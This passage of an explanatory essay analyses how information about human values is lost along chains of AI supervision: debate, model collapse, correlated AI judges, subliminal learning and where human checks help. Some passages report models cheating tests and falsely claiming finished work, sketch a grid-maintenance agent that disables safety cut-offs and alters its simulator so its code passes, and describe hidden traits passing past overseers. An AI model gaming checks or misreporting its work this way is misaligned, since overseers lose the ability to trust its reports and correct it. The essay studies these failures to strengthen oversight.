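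This is plausible, but accuracy could also survive without memory. A yes-or-no verdict is only one bit, so a model could work it out from the evidence in the first round and repeat it in every later round, even as the details that justified it drop out of the discussion. To separate the two explanations, you could give the models trial results for an invented drug, which they could not have read about in pretraining, and check whether their final verdicts were still right.

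The experiment illustrates the theorem more than it tests it, because the support score can be zero even when mutual information is high. For example, an argument that stated the exact opposite of every passage would score zero, but a reader who knew it was reversed could reconstruct all of the evidence. The near-zero score for majority voting is mostly an artifact of the measure, because the final output is a verdict of about 30 characters with no claims to check.

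The pattern across conditions also fits the theorem poorly. If the loss came mainly from closing the loop, access to documents should have helped, but debate with retrieval scored about the same as DebateCV. Self-questioning kept 88% of baseline support without returning to the evidence. Shin emphasises the 0.035 gap between this closed method and the one that repeatedly checks the evidence. The gap between self-questioning and DebateCV is three times as large, so the style of discussion seems to matter more than whether the loop is closed. The method that checks the evidence also removes or qualifies claims it finds unsupported, which would by itself raise the support score.

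Shin also tracked support by round in another debate format, SocraSynth. With GPT-4o, it fell from 0.156 in the first round to 0.125 in the fourth, then rose to 0.131 in the fifth. Mutual information cannot rise in a closed chain, so the small increase is either noise or a sign that the score measures something else. First-round support was already less than half of the single model's 0.349, and the copies had apparently not yet responded to one another, so passing arguments along cannot explain that part of the drop. The scores may not be fully comparable, though, because SocraSynth's overall score of 0.213 is higher than any of these per-round scores.

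*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) applies similar reasoning to societies of AI agents that keep changing with no outside contact, and concludes that their information about human safety constraints inevitably decays. But the inequality shows only that this information cannot increase. A society that kept an exact copy of its original rules and reread it every round would lose none of the information in those rules, though its members might still ignore them.

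### Replacing and accumulating data

The best-known closed loop produces "model collapse", the deterioration of models trained on the output of earlier models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the idea famous in a 2023 preprint and a 2024 paper in *Nature*. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reviews the preprint's results.

In the simplest case, you fit a bell curve to some data, draw the same number of new points from the curve, throw the old data away and fit again. Over many rounds the curve narrows towards a single point, so rare values disappear. Its centre also drifts, and its expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Language models degraded less when Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small model on text from its predecessors. Its perplexity on real text, a measure of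 how badly it predicts, rose at first and then settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

All of this assumes that developers delete the old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared three ways of training a sequence of linear regression models:

- When each model learned only from its predecessor's output, squared error grew in proportion to the number of rounds.
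- When each model learned only from its predecessor but got more data every round, error grew logarithmically.
- When each model learned from the original data and everything generated since, error stayed below a fixed limit.

The second and third methods used the same amount of data, so volume alone does not explain the difference. Keeping the original data lets every new model learn about the target directly from that data, rather than only through the earlier models.

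Whether this counts as avoiding collapse depends on how collapse is defined. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment with an image generator, a standard measure of error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the model had got worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the graph of these results as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped growing. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), some researchers still argued that accumulating data only delays the problem.

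Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, prove that accumulation can prevent collapse even as the share of real data goes to zero, if standard statistical assumptions hold and each round has enough samples. They also construct artificial cases where those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily quickly, even though the same method would find the right answer from real data.

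*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. A model trained entirely on synthetic data need not collapse if all its sources are stable. Collapse spreads from models that receive no information from a stable source to those that learn from them, directly or indirectly. For a supervision chain, this suggests that whether the labels trace back to a stable source matters more than whether people or models wrote them.

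Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give exact bounds on estimation error for normal distributions when data accumulate. If no real data arrive after the first round, the expected squared error of the estimated mean never falls below its starting value and never exceeds twice that value. In their simulation, the error rose by 74%. Accumulation therefore preserves most of what can be learned from the original data, but improving the estimate requires new outside data.

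### A shrinking share of outside data

It might seem that a loop needs some minimum share of outside data in every round. Zenil and colleagues show that the share can fall to zero if its total influence is unlimited. Let P be the true distribution and Qₜ the model's distribution at round t. In each round, a share αₜ of the new distribution comes from P and the rest from the current model:

Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

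Subtracting P from both sides shows that each round multiplies the model's distance from P by 1 − αₜ. After t rounds, the fraction of the initial error that remains is

βₜ = (1 − α₀)(1 − α₁) … (1 − αₜ₋₁)

If every share is below 1, this product goes to zero exactly when the sum α₀ + α₁ + α₂ + … is infinite.

If αₜ = 1/(t + 2), the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum is infinite. The product is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, where each numerator cancels the previous denominator, leaving 1/(t + 1) after t rounds. After 99 rounds, 1% of the initial error remains. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is only about 0.645, and the product never falls below one half.

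| Share of outside data | Error left after 9 rounds | After 99 rounds | After 999 rounds | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% | 50% |
| 1% every round | 91% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |

This calculation assumes that each model learns its mixture perfectly. With finite samples, the noise must also become small relative to the correction from outside data. Zenil and colleagues show that it is enough if αₜ times the number of samples in round t also grows without limit. In their example, round t has (t + 2)² samples, so the round in which outside data make up 1% of the total has 10,000 samples. About 100 of these come from outside, compared with about two in the opening round. The amount of outside data needed per round keeps growing even as its share falls.

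The outside data must also come from the true distribution. If P describes what hurried raters approve of, the model will converge on that, however well the developer chooses the shares.

In Turgeman and Tirer's model, data accumulate in batches of equal size, and a real share of 1/t in each new batch is not enough. This differs from the conclusion of Zenil and colleagues because the two shares are fractions of different quantities. By round t, a new batch makes up about 1/t of the accumulated data. If 1/t of that batch is real, the new real data amount to about 1/t² of the whole, and the sum of those fractions is finite. A real share of 1/ln t is enough, because the fractions are then about 1/(t ln t), and their sum is infinite.

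Convergence can be far too slow to be useful. When synthetic samples make up less than half of each new batch, the squared error of the estimated mean falls at the same rate as with purely real data. Above half, it falls more slowly. At 90% synthetic, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data, and at 99% it takes about 10¹⁵ times as much.

These rates apply when the model cannot distinguish real samples from synthetic ones, so a record of which data came from people can be very valuable. For a pool of a million samples, with 90% to 95% of each new batch synthetic, Turgeman and Tirer calculate that using the whole pool gives about the same accuracy as using only a thousandth of its real samples and no synthetic ones.

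## What human checks still have to supply

Once a model has been trained on most of what people have written, human labels are useful only for the information that this text didn't provide. This information is the term I(V;L|P) in the two-source bound, and it is also what a long chain of AI supervision loses.

### Three missing bits

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely targets, so identifying the right one takes 10 bits. If pretraining rules out all but eight, it supplies 7 bits, and human judgment has to supply the other 3. Three yes-or-no questions would be enough if the labels were perfectly reliable and each question split the remaining candidates in half.

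If each link flips a label 10% of the time, as in the earlier bit-flip example, a label carries at most 0.531 bits after one link, 0.320 after two and 0.198 after three. Dividing 3 bits by these figures and rounding up gives a minimum of 6, 10 and 16 labels. The last column shows the results of a simple method that needs more labels, which is to ask each of the three questions 5, 9 or 15 times and take the majority answer.

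| Links | Minimum labels for 3 bits | Minimum for all 10 bits | Majority voting on three questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 19 | 15 labels, 97% success |
| 2 | 10 | 32 | 27 labels, 96% success |
| 3 | 16 | 51 | 45 labels, 96% success |

More labels can therefore make up for random loss. Even after ten links, the minimum is about 360 labels, which is tiny for AI training. But this works only if the flips are independent. If a judge repeats its mistakes, the developer needs different cases that depend on the same point.

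If a link erases a distinction, as the teacher that always favoured the confident answer did, no number of labels passed through it can restore that distinction. If the second link does this to one of the three open questions, at most 2 of the 3 bits get through, and the last student has to guess between two candidates however many labels it has. Adding human labels at the start of the chain will not help, but a single reliable one that enters after the second link will.

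### What the missing bits are about

The corpus leaves open some choices between conflicting norms, such as whether the patients of a particular clinic want a doctor to tell a dying patient everything or to speak to the family first. In new situations, people may not have a view yet, for example on whether a chatbot that imitates someone's dead mother should ever tell them that it misses them. The corpus contains a lot about grief and honesty, but it may not determine how people would weigh the two here.

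People also change their minds, so time acts like another noisy link in the chain. Suppose a yes-or-no norm has a 2% chance of reversing each year. After ten years, a corpus that recorded the norm correctly has a 17% chance of being wrong about it. The corpus's information about the current norm has fallen from 1 bit to 0.35, and rereading the corpus can't recover the rest.

In a post about their work on human raters at Google DeepMind, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue that people will have to stay involved for reasons like these. They first said that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human values. A commenter objected that people answer differently in different contexts and sometimes disagree with their own answers on reflection. Bridgers and colleagues then restated the claim more carefully, saying that people are by definition the source of information about human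 values, even if that information is hard to get from them. If nobody would endorse an action even under the best conditions, it is not in line with human values.

The commenter accepted this but not the conclusion that real people must stay in the loop, arguing that a committee reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system, so a good enough model could predict its verdict without convening it. This is correct as far as it goes. A model computes such a prediction from what it already has, so the prediction adds no information about V, and if the prediction is always accurate, no information about V was missing. But someone has to convene some real committees and compare their verdicts with the predictions to find out whether the predictions are accurate.

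The commenter also doubts that there is always one accurate answer, because people's conclusions depend on things like what they have read and how someone framed the argument. If that is right, some of V is not settled until people deliberate, so no earlier corpus can contain it.

### Supplying information and pointing a model at it

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, describes the central challenge of alignment as getting enough bits of information about human values to narrow the search to acceptable solutions. One reply is that almost any web page or street camera carries such information, and that the harder problem is narrowing a model's behaviour down to anything in particular. The amount of information in a message sets only an upper limit on what you can do with it. For example, you still need a translator to understand someone whose language you don't speak, however fast your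 connection to them is.

Wentworth answers that a bit is the ability to halve a search space, so a signal that doesn't narrow the search carries no information about human values. The scarce bits are the ones that are about those values.

The disagreement is partly about the word "information". In Shannon's sense the critic is right, since a signal can contain much information that a given model cannot use. But neither Shannon information nor usable information captures a further difficulty. Suppose labels have picked out the right target from the eight, and two students fit every label. One does what the target recommends, while the other does whatever a rater who holds those values would approve of. They behave differently only where the rater would be fooled. Both students have all 10 bits about V, so the data processing inequality doesn't distinguish them. Separating them requires a case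 where the right answer and the approved answer differ, and someone who knows that they differ.

Some evidence suggests that models fail to act on what they presumably know. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites developers' reports on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples. Both models very likely learned in pretraining that people don't want false reports of finished work. It therefore isn't obvious that more labels about people's wishes would fix the problem, though checks on what the model actually did might.

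### How many bits a designer must convey

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to count the bits that a safe objective requires. A designer has a true reward function r\*, which scores every possible outcome, and sends a message M about it. A very capable agent builds a proxy reward r̂ from the message and maximises that instead:

r\* → M → r̂

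A message of k bits conveys at most k bits, so k ≥ I(r\*; r̂). The lower bound on k therefore depends on how large I(r\*; r̂) has to be before it is safe to maximise r̂.

They set the safety threshold between two baselines. An agent with no information about the world or the designer's wishes is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays there. An agent that understands the world and maximises an arbitrary reward may do enormous damage. Let T be the threshold, and let ε be the second agent's average performance plus half its standard deviation. Under the theorem's assumptions, an agent that performs at T or better needs

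I(r\*; r̂) ≥ D(T‖ε) / a

Here D is the divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability T and one that lands heads with probability ε. The attainability, a, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried. This chance is averaged over the worlds the agent might be in, and a is the average for the easiest outcome.

If T is 0.5 and ε is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If the agent can reach any outcome, a is 1 and the minimum is also about 4 bits. If a is one in a million, the minimum is about 4 million bits. The minimum grows as a shrinks because the designer has to specify the reward before the agent learns which outcomes are possible, so the message has to work like a list of safe outcomes long enough that at least one will be available.

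Marklund and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. An outcome is a whole future history of requests, data and logs. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and an adequate list might need millions or billions of outcomes. A shorter specification leaves room for loopholes. For instance, an agent rewarded for reducing outages might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so its code still passes the tests.

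The loophole is realistic, but the bit count depends on a strong assumption. The theorem treats the rewards of different outcomes as independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about a blackout that lasts a second longer. In a second theorem, outcomes fall into known groups, and all outcomes in a group have the same reward. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly lowers the count, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. That seems wrong for the groups people care about. "The lights stay on and nobody has disabled the safety cut-offs" covers a vast number of histories, and at least one of them will usually be attainable. The attainability of the group is then close to 1, and the bound drops to a few bits.

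Pretraining can teach a model which outcomes people consider alike, so it may remove most of the multiplier. The count also includes everything the agent learns about r\* from human text, so labels have to supply only the rest.

The theorem is more useful as an argument about when to specify the objective. It applies to an objective that the designer fixes in advance, and Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the objective while the agent works. If the agent first finds out which outcomes it can achieve and then asks the designer to choose, the designer no longer needs to plan for every contingency. Choosing one of eight achievable outcomes takes 3 bits, but the designer has to understand all eight, and the agent has to describe them honestly.

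### Agreement between models

Models trained on similar text share a side channel that can mislead all of them at once. Suppose every model gets 5% of yes-or-no questions wrong because of the shared text, and each model independently errs on 5% of the rest. When two judges agree, they are wrong 5.8% of the time, and when ten all agree, they are wrong 8.1% of the time. The error rate rises because ten judges often fail to agree on an ordinary question but always agree on a misleading one.

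Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree 82% of the time if their errors were independent. If they agree 91% of the time instead, κ is 0.5. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities, and on multiple-choice questions it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

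The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more capable models were more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%.

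Later papers convert the correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, that number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested panels on pairs of chatbot answers with trusted labels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, and took the majority view of 100 people as correct.

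| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

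The three frontier judges in the second row come from different companies, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. They shared mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A mix of strong and weak models gave more independent evidence, but its majority vote was less accurate, at 91.5% against 93.3% for the three frontier models.

When all nine of Kohli's model judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap in overall accuracy between the panel and independent judges. People often disagree about the sentence pairs in this test, so some of the judges' shared errors may be defensible readings that most people don't choose.

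The highest correlations are in forecasting, but they are the hardest to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Because the outcome is the same for every model, two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

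### Traits in data that looks meaningless

A supervisor's output can also contain information that a student picks up but a human overseer does not notice. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the experiment. Cloud's team told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to owls, then trained a student, the same model without the owl instruction, on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often. Misaligned behaviour also passed from teacher to student through lists of numbers.

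Gisler and colleagues used ordinary sentences instead. A teacher model with a preference for dolphins paraphrased sentences that had nothing to do with animals, and strict filters removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Training on the paraphrases raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19 points. When the sentences were insults about dolphins, the preference still rose by 18 points. The same insults had no significant effect when a teacher with no favourite animal paraphrased them. The effect was strong for dolphins and eagles but weak or statistically insignificant for the other three animals.

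*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports effects ranging from very large to almost zero. A student trained on unrelated output from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named Trump in 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student of an ordinary teacher. Another model, Ministral 8B, hardly responded to any of the traits tested.

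van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a logistic classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. The lists therefore contained almost no usable information for a logistic reader, although a copy of the teacher could learn from them. This is compatible with the data processing inequality, because the extra information is about the teacher and not about what people want.

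It is unclear how much this matters for full-scale training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied open models with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on instead of all the weights. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also mostly disappeared when the test prompt differed from the training prompt. One student model named wolves in 97.9% of answers with its training system prompt, and in 13.0% with an empty one. The replication also used LoRA, so it can't show whether the effect occurs when all the weights are trained. Many of the original results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI has not published how that service trains models.

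Overseers have some defences even if the data looks clean. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in eight new tasks and presents a method that can detect and prevent the transfer without harming task performance. Overseers can also test the data more directly by training a student on a sample of it and questioning the student. The questions have to be broad because a student may pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's own, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026).

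### Where to place human checks

Using a person's verdict in place of an AI's changes accuracy by

P(person right, AI wrong) − P(person wrong, AI right)

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared human and AI answers to 3,957 safety-related questions, using the most common answer of three raters as the human verdict. People were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of the questions, while the AI was right and people wrong on 15.5%, so using the human verdict every time would have lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. Using it only where people were right and the AI wrong would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%.

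Nobody has a reliable way to find those cases. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal and other settings, and even the best selection rule for each one did slightly worse on average than the better single source. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, but selecting cases by confidence gained only 0.4 points. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Some of the apparent room for improvement is also luck. On yes-or-no questions, a coin flip corrects half of an AI's mistakes, but no rule can pick out the correct flips in advance.

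These questions all had reference answers, and many were about facts or reasoning, where people have no special authority. Human effort should be worth more on questions whose answers depend on what people want. The best of those to ask are the ones that divide the remaining candidates. With eight candidates and a 10% error rate, a question that splits them four against four yields 0.531 bits. The yield falls to 0.253 bits if seven of the eight agree, and to zero if they all do.

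This rule will miss a blind spot that all the models share, because they agree on those cases too. Some checks should therefore go to random cases. If the models share a blind spot on 5% of cases, 59 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the blind spot covers 1% of cases, the same chance requires 299 checks. The person checking also has to recognise the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues warn that training for human approval concentrates the remaining errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them, so a few slow, expert checks may be more useful than many quick ones.

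People should give their own answer before they see the AI's, because a rater who copies the AI's verdict adds no information. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, human errors correlated less with a model's errors than two models' errors did with each other (0.41 against 0.60). But when raters saw a list of possible answers from Claude Sonnet, their accuracy on the questions that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In an earlier study of fact-checking, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people also relied too much on an AI's verdicts and explanations. Showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

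A human label gives the last student the most information if it doesn't have to pass through other noisy links first, though early labels can be more useful overall if many students will learn from them. But only a check on the last student can reveal a loss wherever in the chain it occurs.

If that check shows that the student has missed a distinction, and the models have no other source for it, people can use the data processing inequality to find the link that erased it. No model's output after that link contains the distinction, so in a chain of eight links, people can test the fourth model's output, then the second's or the sixth's, and find the faulty link in three tests. They should add the new human labels just after that link.
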